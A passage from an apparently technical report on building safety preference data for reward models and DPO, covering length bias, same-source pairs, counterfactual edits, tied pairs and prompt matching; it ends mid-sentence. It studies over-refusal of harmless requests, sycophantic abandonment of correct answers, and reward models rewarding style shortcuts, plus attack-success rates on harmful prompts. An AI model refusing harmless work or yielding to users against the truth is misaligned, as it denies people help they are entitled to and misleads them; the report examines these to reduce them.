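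In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). In refusal data, the shorter answer can win more often, as it does in Anthropic's harmlessness data. A length correction that suits the whole mixture can therefore be wrong for the safety data, as an example in *Patterning in Practice* shows.

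The researchers started with a reward model trained on 74,508 pairs from a public dataset. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. They then calculated weights meant to make the model rely less on style and used them to train a new reward model. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for those the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

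The correction worked as intended when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, raising accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. But RM-Bench also includes safety prompts that a model *should* answer, where the right choice is a full response and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, about the level of guessing, when the full response was longer or more formatted than the refusal, and from 92.2% to 75.4% when the two had the same style.

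Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred over a refusal less than half as long. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model not to favor needless refusals. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and in 27% of them the swap had made the refusal the preferred response. Length explained roughly 60% of the reduction in weight.

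When the researchers set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and trained again, the 44-point drop shrank to 13 points, and the improvement on misleading styles remained. Choosing weights with separate targets for each kind of prompt reduced the drop to 1.7 points but increased the loss on another benchmark from 1.4 points to 4.3. A cruder scheme that based the weights only on length did much worse than the original one. It overcorrected, and the model became more accurate when style favored the wrong answer than when it favored the right one.

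This is unusually direct evidence of the problem this report covers, because the correction itself taught a reward model to undervalue good answers to harmless requests. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the weights and measure their effects. Restoring the 2,112 pairs is still a fairly convincing test of the cause. Developers should put pairs in which only one answer is a refusal into separate strata before correcting for length.

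### Taking both answers from the same model

The model that wrote an answer is also a nuisance attribute, and developers can match it exactly by taking both answers from one model. *More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, is the main evidence for doing this with safety pairs. The team fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from the PKU safety data, using seven ways of making the pairs.

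In the safety test, each model responded to 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is better. "Own" means an answer from the model being trained. A reward model picked the best and worst answers.

| Chosen / rejected | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
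|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own best / own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Best / worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best / worst from the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o / own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model / own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
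| Original chosen answer / own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

Pairs made entirely from a model's own answers gave the safest result for all six models. Using a stronger model's answers as the chosen side was among the worst options, although the dataset's original chosen answers did about as badly. The same pattern appeared with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Many responses from the safest models, those trained on their own answers, avoided the worst kind of harm without using a standard refusal. By GPT-4o's scores, an average of 14.3% of attacks on these models succeeded. The average was 54% by a second measure, which counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. The team didn't rate the responses' helpfulness, so it is unknown whether they were any good.

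The team tested general knowledge and reasoning only in models trained on pairs for 10,000 general prompts, so the results don't show whether safety training on mismatched pairs made ordinary answers worse. Average scores hardly depended on how the team made the pairs, but some individual scores varied more. For example, the newer Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen side, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs.

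### Separability, training loss and the failure of length control

Wang and colleagues think the mismatched pairs let the model take a shortcut, learning to imitate one source and avoid another instead of learning what makes an answer safe. To check this, they trained a linear classifier, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of features, to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. When each pair contained one answer from GPT-4o and one from the model itself, the classifier scored nearly every chosen answer close to 1 and nearly every rejected one close to 0. When both answers came from the same model, the scores overlapped much more.

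Across models and datasets, attacks succeeded most often when the classifier's error was very low. The safest models came from data with a moderate error. When chosen and rejected answers were very hard to tell apart, the models were somewhat less safe, perhaps because the pairs contained too little information about safety. However, a low error alone doesn't prove that the data contains a shortcut, because a dataset in which every chosen answer refuses and every rejected one complies would also be easy to separate, for a legitimate reason.

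The training curves fit the same explanation. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, the value for a coin flip. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen side, it fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With the model's own answers on both sides, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Once a pair's loss has fallen to 0.01, the pair has about a fiftieth of its initial influence on the model. If the model can reach that point by recognizing GPT-4o's style, it is likely to learn little else from the pair, even though the loss is low.

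The team then tried to remove the shortcut by controlling one attribute at a time. When they used pairs that set the dataset's original chosen answers against a model's own answers, 51% of attacks succeeded.

| Control | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Equal relevance scores within each pair | 53% |

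With only 100 test prompts, two-point changes mean nothing, and even the nine-point rise could be chance. None of the controls clearly helped. The length control was also weak because it equalized the average lengths of the two groups but still let lengths differ within each pair. More fundamentally, each control left all the other differences between the two sources in place. A model needs only one reliable cue, so removing one achieves little if several others work just as well. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same danger, which they call bias substitution, in correcting a reward for a single attribute.

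### Is it the match, or the model's own voice?

Wang and colleagues also offer another explanation, that models may learn safety best from text that resembles their own output. This is plausible, since training on answers a model might give should affect its behavior more directly than training on answers it would never write. Pairs from the model's own answers have both a matched source and a familiar style, so we can't tell which of the two explains the best result in the table.

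The human-labeled pairs and the pairs in the table's last row have the same chosen answers. In the last row, the model's own answer replaces the original rejected one, which makes the data more like the model's output. With this change, the average attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 56.5%, and it rose for all six models, when it should have fallen if familiarity mattered most.

Bad labels could explain part of that rise. Nobody checked that the model's own answer was less safe than the chosen one. Some of the dataset's chosen answers were picked only because the alternative was worse, so a harmful answer may sometimes have been preferred to a refusal. This is less likely when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, since it normally declines such requests, yet training on those pairs gave almost equally bad results. The mismatch between sources therefore best explains the largest differences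 in the table. Familiarity may explain the smaller gap between the human-labeled pairs and the model's own, but so might better labels from the reward model. To settle this, someone would need to train on pairs from a single model other than the one being trained, with the same reward model choosing the preferred answers.

Research on flattery provides separate evidence that the difference between sources matters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. About half of the training pairs used chosen answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a very small one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

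Training on only those pairs produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, with the same resemblance to the model's own output, so only the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers had changed.

The problem was not visible in the pairs. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. Because these rates were already so close, matching the pairs on visible agreement would not have helped. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not solve the problem, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight improvement from removing 30,000 with a different detector. These experiments concern giving in to users, not safety or poor output,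 but they suggest that a trait can pass from the source models to the trained one even when no single pair displays it.

Matching the source can also remove a contrast in quality that improves general skills. *Olmo 3* deliberately paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one to get this contrast. When the answers came from a pool of mostly strong models instead, the average benchmark score was 55.4, no better than with the older data (55.5). Making sure the pool included weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the score to 57.4. Combining those pairs with the large-against-small pairs raised it to 60.4.

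As a reasonable compromise, safety pairs can take both answers from one model, preferably the one in training, while pairs for general skills can come from a varied pool in which no model always supplies the preferred answer. Blank and colleagues found that general-skill pairs of this kind, drawn from 23 models, caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

Using a single source still can't improve the answers. If a model's only safe answers to questions about drug doses are one-line refusals, sampling it more often will mostly produce more of them, and the reward model will have nothing better to select.

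## Writing new pairs by controlled editing, and adding ties

If a dataset has no long, useful safe answers, someone has to create them, usually by having a language model change one attribute of existing answers and leave the rest alone (a counterfactual edit). Researchers have tested this method mostly on general data, to stop reward models from favoring long or showy answers. The one experiment below that uses safety pairs links safety to emojis rather than to poor output.

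### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "What can I mix to make a stronger cleaner for my shower?" The question is innocent, but some household products give off toxic gas when combined. A developer needs four answers to vary safety and detail independently. Italicized text replaces the hazardous content.

| | Detailed | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Don't mix cleaners, because some pairs give off toxic gas. Use one at a time. For limescale, spray on white vinegar, wait 20 minutes, scrub and rinse. For soap scum, use dish soap and warm water. Leave mold for another day, and treat it with a mold remover with the window open. | Don't mix cleaners. Use one product and rinse. |
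| Unsafe | Mix *two products that react to give off a toxic gas* in *these amounts*. For limescale, spray the mixture on, wait 20 minutes, scrub and rinse. For soap scum, add warm water. For mold, use *a stronger mixture* and leave it on overnight. | *The same two products*, half and half. |

These answers make six possible pairs, and five are useful.

| Winner | Loser | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
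| Safe, detailed | Unsafe, detailed | Harm loses, however thorough the answer |
| Safe, curt | Unsafe, curt | Harm loses, however brief the answer |
| Safe, detailed | Safe, curt | Between safe answers, the more useful one wins |
| Safe, curt | Unsafe, detailed | Safety matters more than detail |
| Safe, detailed | Unsafe, curt | A safe answer can be the longer one |

The remaining pair sets two harmful answers against each other. It is best left out, because either label would reward a harmful answer.

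In most ordinary refusal data, people preferred a curt safe answer to a detailed unsafe one, so we can't tell whether they objected to the harm or to the detail. Adding the two pairs in which both answers have the same level of detail lets us tell, because the answers in each pair differ only in safety.

Like other matched pairs, these two can't correct a model's existing bias toward curt answers, but the pair of safe answers can. However, the winner in that pair is also much longer, so many such pairs could teach the model to ramble. Adding a fifth answer would guard against this. It would be the detailed safe answer padded to twice its length with no new information, and it should lose to the original.

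Nobody seems to have trained a model on complete sets like this for safety, though several teams have built parts of one.

### Same content at a new length, new content at the same length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made edits of both kinds. From a public collection of 699,000 pairs, they selected those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then sampled 50,000. They proceeded as follows:

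1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers to match the length of their rivals without changing the meaning, for example by deleting filler or repeating a point.
2. It also rewrote answers to change the content at the same length, for example by replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one.
3. A small classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed, as intended. This step removed about 1% of the edits.
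4. An existing reward model scored each original pair, then scored it again with one answer replaced by a version of a different length. If the preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, the team called the pair length-biased.

By this test, 47% of the pairs were length-biased. When the reward model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A was trimmed to B's length, the team added the trimmed A and B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also paired original answers with worse versions of the same length. In total, they trained on about 412,000 new pairs.

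To test the result, they used pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs and the retrained one on 49.3%, which is a large change but only brings it to about chance. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, average accuracy was near chance both before retraining (48.6%) and after (50.6%). Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. The retrained model had evidently stopped favoring length, but these scores give little evidence that it had learned to favor quality.

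The method looks better when the two reward models are used to train chatbots. Answers became a little over half as long, and the win rate against Llama 2, after a statistical correction for length, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Without the correction, it rose less, from 28.5% to 32.6%. Perhaps a reward model whose scores don't depend on length is enough to stop a chatbot from rambling.

On safety data, the flip test would usually run in the opposite direction. A developer would cut the harmful answer to the length of the refusal and check whether the reward model still prefers the refusal. If it doesn't, it probably preferred the original refusal because it was shorter. The new labels should come from people or a written policy. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the reward model's reversed scores, but a reward model that confuses curtness with safety would label safety data poorly.

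### Answers borrowed from other prompts

An older method needs no editing. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reused answers that had been written for other prompts. Suppose winning answers often contain bold text. If a bold answer about cooking appears under a question about taxes, it should lose to any answer about taxes, so bold text now appears among the losers too. The team labeled the new pairs by three rules:

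- If both answers were written for the prompt, the original winner still wins.
- If only one was, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

This gave 14 new pairs for every original one. The team took a random half of the new pairs and dropped those that an ordinary reward model already judged well. This left 2.4 million training pairs, including the original 700,000.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. After correction for length, a chatbot trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of the time, up from 33.5%. The ties contributed little to this gain, since the win rate was 51.7% without them.

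Liu and colleagues also added a nuisance attribute by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning answers. They then had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which contained the same phrase. The model trained with borrowed answers picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

The rules need to change for safety data. They rank even a rejected answer above any answer borrowed from another prompt, on the assumption that the rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. Under a harmful prompt, this would rank a harmful answer above a borrowed refusal, even though "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request. The safety score rose anyway, possibly because only about 4% of the team's pairs came from a safety dataset.

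Under a harmless prompt, the same rule has the effect a developer wants, because a borrowed refusal loses to a real answer and stock refusals therefore appear among the losers. It is sensible to borrow answers only for harmless prompts.

### Editing the attributes that matter

The edits in the length study required the team to know which nuisance attribute to attack. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid this by editing only the attributes that *should* decide the preference. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

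1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers one attribute at a time, improving a weak answer or worsening a strong one. The better version wins.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, are placed under an unrelated question and labeled as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and the team keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

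For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when Δ is zero, so training pushes the two scores together.

The ties compensate for side effects of the edits. Editing an answer to make it more accurate may also make it longer, and training on the pair would then reward length as well. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, the added accuracy doesn't matter, but the answers still differ in length. Labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to ignore that difference.

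The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench for reward models that compare two answers directly. All were trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset.

| Base model | Original pairs | With borrowed answers | With Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 74.0% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 42.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% |

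Borrowed answers slightly reduced the largest model's safety accuracy here, though they had raised it in the earlier study with different data. Crome's gains elsewhere were less consistent. For example, it sometimes did worse than borrowed answers on chat questions, including the difficult ones.

Another test is closer to the problem of safe but useless output. A chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. With Crome, fewer of the chosen answers to harmful prompts were harmful, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed about the same, so the safety gain didn't come from refusing more often in general. The test didn't measure how good the remaining answers were.

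Srivastava and colleagues compared several kinds of tie, and every kind did better than edits without ties. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On a test with reworded and cluttered inputs, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer until its content matched the winner's.

Pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie is risky for safety data. Suppose one answer explains how to commit a break-in, the other declines to, and the new question is about pasta. Neither answer helps with pasta, but only one is harmful. Labeling them a tie would teach the reward model to ignore harm. A developer should use this method only when the two answers are equally safe.

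### What a rewrite changes by accident

The main weakness of every method that relies on editing is that the editor changes more than it was asked to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel, but it also fixed the spelling.

In one case, a reward model gave the original review, which began with a vowel and had typos, a score of −7.6. The rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, got −5.6. The spelling caused the difference, but comparing the two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

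The researchers solved this by having GPT-4o rewrite the first rewrite, changing the opening back to a vowel. The spelling stayed correct, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer.

Let Re(y, 1) be answer y edited to have the attribute, and let Re(y, 0) be y edited to remove it. R is the reward.

- If y has the attribute: effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
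- If y lacks it: effect = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all answers estimates how much the attribute itself changes the reward. Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, so the editor must fix typos as often when adding a vowel as when removing one. Second, the accidental changes must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present.

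As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

On several leading reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than the double rewrite did. One of these models was built to correct length bias and other faults. By the double-rewrite estimate, it improved less than it seemed to and may have started penalizing complexity.

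An example from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data shows how this could go wrong in safety work. In the original answer, the assistant apologized, said it didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. GPT-4o, asked only to make the tone more positive, also added an explanation of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o made the tone negative again, it kept the explanation, and the reward fell to 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of positive tone at 0.031, but comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.014. Most of the difference comes from turning a non-answer into an answer.

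*RATE* measures reward models, but its idea also applies to building training data. In the shower example, the same editor should produce all four answers, lightly rewriting any that already exist, so that the editor's style doesn't distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

The assumption about direction is doubtful when the edit changes safety itself. An editor that has had safety training will readily make a harmful answer safe. If asked to make a safe answer harmful, it may refuse, leave out steps or add a warning. The unsafe answers would then be vaguer than the safe ones, or only they would have warnings. The developer should run the audit again on the edited pairs before training on them.

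Some attributes also make no sense for some answers. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues found such cases by reading samples.

### Ties with random winners

Adding ties can also correct a dataset without changing the training method. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers that differ in nuisance attributes, choose each winner by coin flip, and train with DPO as usual.

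Ties can reduce a model's preference for shorter answers even though their labels are random. Suppose two answers are equally safe and the model scores the shorter one 1.39 higher, as in the earlier invented example. The loss is 0.22 if the coin flip picks the shorter answer as the winner and 1.61 if it picks the longer one, so the average is 0.92. A model with no preference would have a loss of 0.69 either way, so training reduces the preference. The tie doesn't directly change the weight on safety, because the two answers don't differ in safety.

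The labels on tied pairs have to be balanced. If most of them marked the curt answer as better, the model would learn the bias the ties were meant to remove.

Moya and colleagues also give a formula for how much the nuisance weight shrinks, using the same straight-line approximation as in their account of where the weight comes from. With a single nuisance attribute, such as shortness, it is

new weight / old weight ≤ aB / (aB + (1 − a)T)

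Here a is the share of ordinary pairs in the combined data, B is the average squared difference in shortness in the ordinary pairs, and T is the same average in the ties. With 30% ties that differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs, the weight falls to at most 70% of its old size. With the same share of ties but T five times B, it falls to at most 32%, so ties with a large difference in length are much more useful.

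In the invented dataset, making ties 30% of the data means adding 429 tied pairs to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The exact logistic weight on shortness then falls from 1.39 to 0.58, a larger drop than the formula guarantees. When two answers are equally safe, the probability that the model favors the shorter one falls from 80% to 64%. The weight on safety falls only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.03.

The main test on a language model used the hotel task, where DPO alone had left the model relying on irrelevant facts such as lobby size. Adding ties, which were pairs of hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant facts, raised accuracy from 64% to 87% under the reversed correlation and from 74% to 83% with no correlation. Accuracy under the original correlation stayed at 92%.

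The tie-trained model did better under the reversed correlation than under no correlation. If it had ignored the irrelevant facts, the two scores should have been about equal, unless one set of test questions was easier. It may have learned a slight bias against those facts.

The model with ties also saw more training data, which could explain the gain. Thornley and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt this. In the small neural network, adding more ordinary pairs left accuracy under reversal at about 25%, whereas making a quarter of the data ties raised it to around 70%. And accuracy under reversal reached only 77% when the hotel ties had little contrast in the irrelevant facts, although the number of ties was the same.

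They also compare ties with pairs built to oppose a bias, such as a long safe answer beating a short harmful one. Opposing pairs usually reduce the bias more per example, but too many could reverse it, so that a model that liked short answers comes to dislike them. Ties push the weight on an attribute toward zero and no further. They can also reduce biases that nobody has identified, if the tied answers happen to differ in those attributes.

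For the shower question, one useful tie would be two copies of the detailed safe answer, one of which opens with an apology. Another would be two copies of an *unsafe* answer with the same difference, to teach that an apology doesn't make harmful advice safer. The detailed and curt safe answers are not a tie, since the detailed one is more useful. Labeling them equal would train the model to ignore quality.

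### Choosing which ties to use

A tie does nothing if the model already scores its two answers equally, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya and colleagues) selects ties that the model scores unequally to get more from a limited number of them. The method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then calculates its margin on each candidate tie (the difference between the DPO rewards of the two answers). It keeps the ties with the largest margins, whichever answer scores higher, and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus those ties.

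For a log-linear model, the push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero when m is zero and levels off when m is large. A large margin also suggests that the tie differs in the attributes the model relies on most. If the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

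This increases with the size of m, so choosing the pairs with the largest margins is the best rule for someone who knows only the margins. The rule needs no list of nuisance attributes, and the model scores each answer only once.

The researchers tested the rule on the filtered PKU-SafeRLHF pairs described earlier. They inserted copies of one emoji into both answers, usually more into the safe one, but in the test pairs the safe answer usually had fewer. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy of itself that had no emojis.

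| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pairs with emojis, reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Hotels, reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |

On the safety pairs, 500 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On hotels, 300 selected ties were enough to beat 750 random ones. A method that needed more compute, because it estimated each tie's effect from the model's gradients, did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on the safety pairs.

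This is the only experiment here that corrects a false cue for safety in real safety pairs, but the cue was artificial. Deleting an emoji doesn't change the advice in an answer, but making a vague answer specific means adding information, which also makes it better. Emojis also don't make an answer worse to read the way a curt refusal does. The 68.4% score is still a weak result, since guessing scores 50%.

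Choosing ties by margin could also backfire with natural answers. A large margin may mean that the model relies on a nuisance attribute, or that one answer really is better and the pair was wrongly labeled a tie. In the second case, the rule would select the worst mistakes first. This could not happen with the emoji ties, whose answers differed only in their emojis. With natural ties, a person should check the selected pairs before training. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties.

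### Who decides that two answers are equal

The forum commenter who had worried about labels based on looks raised the same difficulty. Developers can judge an answer at a glance or after careful study, but neither method shows for certain how good it is. A pair that looks equal after careful study is only approximately tied, and its label keeps any errors made in that study.

The reply accepted this. Ties can't make a model better than the most careful judgment available, but they can reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance. They address the wrong lessons a model has learned from correct labels, not errors in the labels themselves.

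This still gives ties an advantage over asking which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better. Thornley and colleagues argue that nuisance attributes are especially likely to sway such close calls. If a judge favors apologetic answers, most close calls will go to the apologetic answer, and training on them will strengthen the bias, whereas a coin flip would favor neither answer.

The judge's bias can still affect which pairs count as ties. A judge with the apology bias that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured would reject the apology ties that a safety dataset needs most. It might instead accept pairs in which the apologetic answer is worse, and random labels would then teach the model that the difference in quality doesn't matter. When two answers differ only in an inserted phrase, the developer knows the content is equal and doesn't need a judge. Other ties need careful human review,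 at least of a sample.

Many datasets leave out natural ties. For example, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used excluded pairs with similar scores because those pairs were more likely to be mislabeled. Mislabeling doesn't matter for tie training, which replaces each label with a coin flip. A developer who has the original scores could recover some of these pairs and check whether the answers are equally safe as well as equally good.

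## Choosing prompts so that refusal follows harm and not topic

Balancing and editing the answers leaves the prompts unchanged. A request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi contains harmless words such as "help" and "wifi". If refusals are preferred only on prompts like this one, those words predict refusal just as well as the harm does, and the model may refuse to help someone who has forgotten their own password. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programming question that sounds violent.

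Over-refusal is the most obvious form of the learned trade-off, because the user gets no answer at all. Most of the studies below count refusals but don't rate the quality of the answers that models do give. Most also use supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to preference pairs.

### What carries over to preference pairs

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. The word "wifi" can matter only in combination with a trait of the answer, as in "refusing is good when the prompt mentions wifi". A small invented model shows how such a rule arises. Let the gap be the score of a refusal minus the score of a helpful answer:

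gap = a + b × (prompt is harmful) + c × (prompt mentions wifi)

Each condition in parentheses equals 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose training finds the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that make the gap at least 1 where the refusal should win and at most −1 where it should lose. A simple logistic model trained for a long time tends toward weights in these proportions.

| Prompts in the training pairs | a | b | c | Gap on a harmless wifi question |
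|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wifi requests only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 (refuses) |
| Plus harmless questions on other topics | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| Plus harmless wifi questions instead | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 (helps) |

Harmless questions on other topics teach the model not to refuse everything. But harm and wifi still always occur together, so the model learns to link refusal to both. Only harmless wifi questions can separate the two. Anthropic's combined dataset resembles the second row, since its ordinary prompts are mostly on different topics from its provocative ones.

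Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why the problem can persist even when every label is correct. For a harmless prompt, they define a margin m as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One training step on harmful prompts changes it by about

η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here η is the step size, and g_harm is the average gradient of the loss on harmful prompts. g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for the harmless prompt when it is paired with a refusal and with a helpful answer, respectively. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harm was more similar to g_refuse than to g_help for prompts that merely sound dangerous. Learning to refuse harmful prompts therefore pushed the model toward refusing these as well.

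These gradients come from supervised fine-tuning, but DPO's reward gap is β times the change in the same margin m. DPO also lowers the probability of the harmful answer, so the size of the push could differ. In Chehbouni and colleagues' DPO experiment, refusals of harmless prompts rose to 34%, which is consistent with this account.

### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the effect of the harmless words directly. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrote the request to keep them. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o declined to answer a rewrite, the team generated another.

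The team then fine-tuned a modified Llama 3 that normally refuses few requests. Some runs used only harmful requests paired with refusals. Others also used harmless requests with helpful answers and gave the refusals a weight of 0.2 in the loss. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewrites.

| Test prompts | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
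| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Harm removed, then reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One event or object dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The 100% figure is less informative than it looks, since a model trained only on refusals might refuse almost anything. The last column is better evidence because it shows that refusals fell as the prompts became less like the harmful requests, so the model was responding partly to that similarity.

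To correct this, Xue and colleagues paired 248 of the harmless rewrites with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this approach with training on about 22,000 generic prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

| | Before training | 22,000 generic prompts | 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts refused* | | | |
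| Math problems (GSM-8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful prompts not refused* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

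The matched prompts did much better on every harmless test, but they also led to more compliance with harmful requests. All five refusal rates in the table are higher than before training, contrary to the paper's claim that matched prompts brought refusals "below the baseline level". Across the four combinations of model and training method in the paper, matched prompts brought refusals below the original level in only two of 20 comparisons.

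The paper's "Avg." column for these results is also misleading. It is the sum of two averages, the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the compliance rate on harmful ones. The original model and the one trained on generic prompts both score about 90, although the first answers nearly everything and the second refuses nearly everything.

The model trained with generic prompts refused 96% of math problems, which is suspiciously high after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a Llama model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 Alpaca prompts, and it still solved about 56% of the same kind of problem, though with eight worked examples to guide it. The advantage of matched prompts is probably smaller under more typical settings.

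The prompts had to match closely. When the harmless training data came from rewrites that dropped one event or object, the model refused 54.6% of the general questions, nearly as many as with generic prompts. When the rewrites dropped several, it refused 60.3%. These looser rewrites did make the model safer, cutting its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 8.0% to about 4%.

Xue and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference training, with a reward set by a rule that checked each answer for harm. With generic prompts, the model refused no math problems but refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard set. Matched prompts cut refusals on the hard set to 57.1%, but raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%. The topic problem evidently isn't limited to supervised fine-tuning, and the correction reduced safety more here. Both measures rely on stock refusal phrases, so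 a vague reply without one counts as compliance, and nobody checked whether the answers were good.

In a second test, by Chen and colleagues, safety declined less. They fine-tuned three chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that sound risky.

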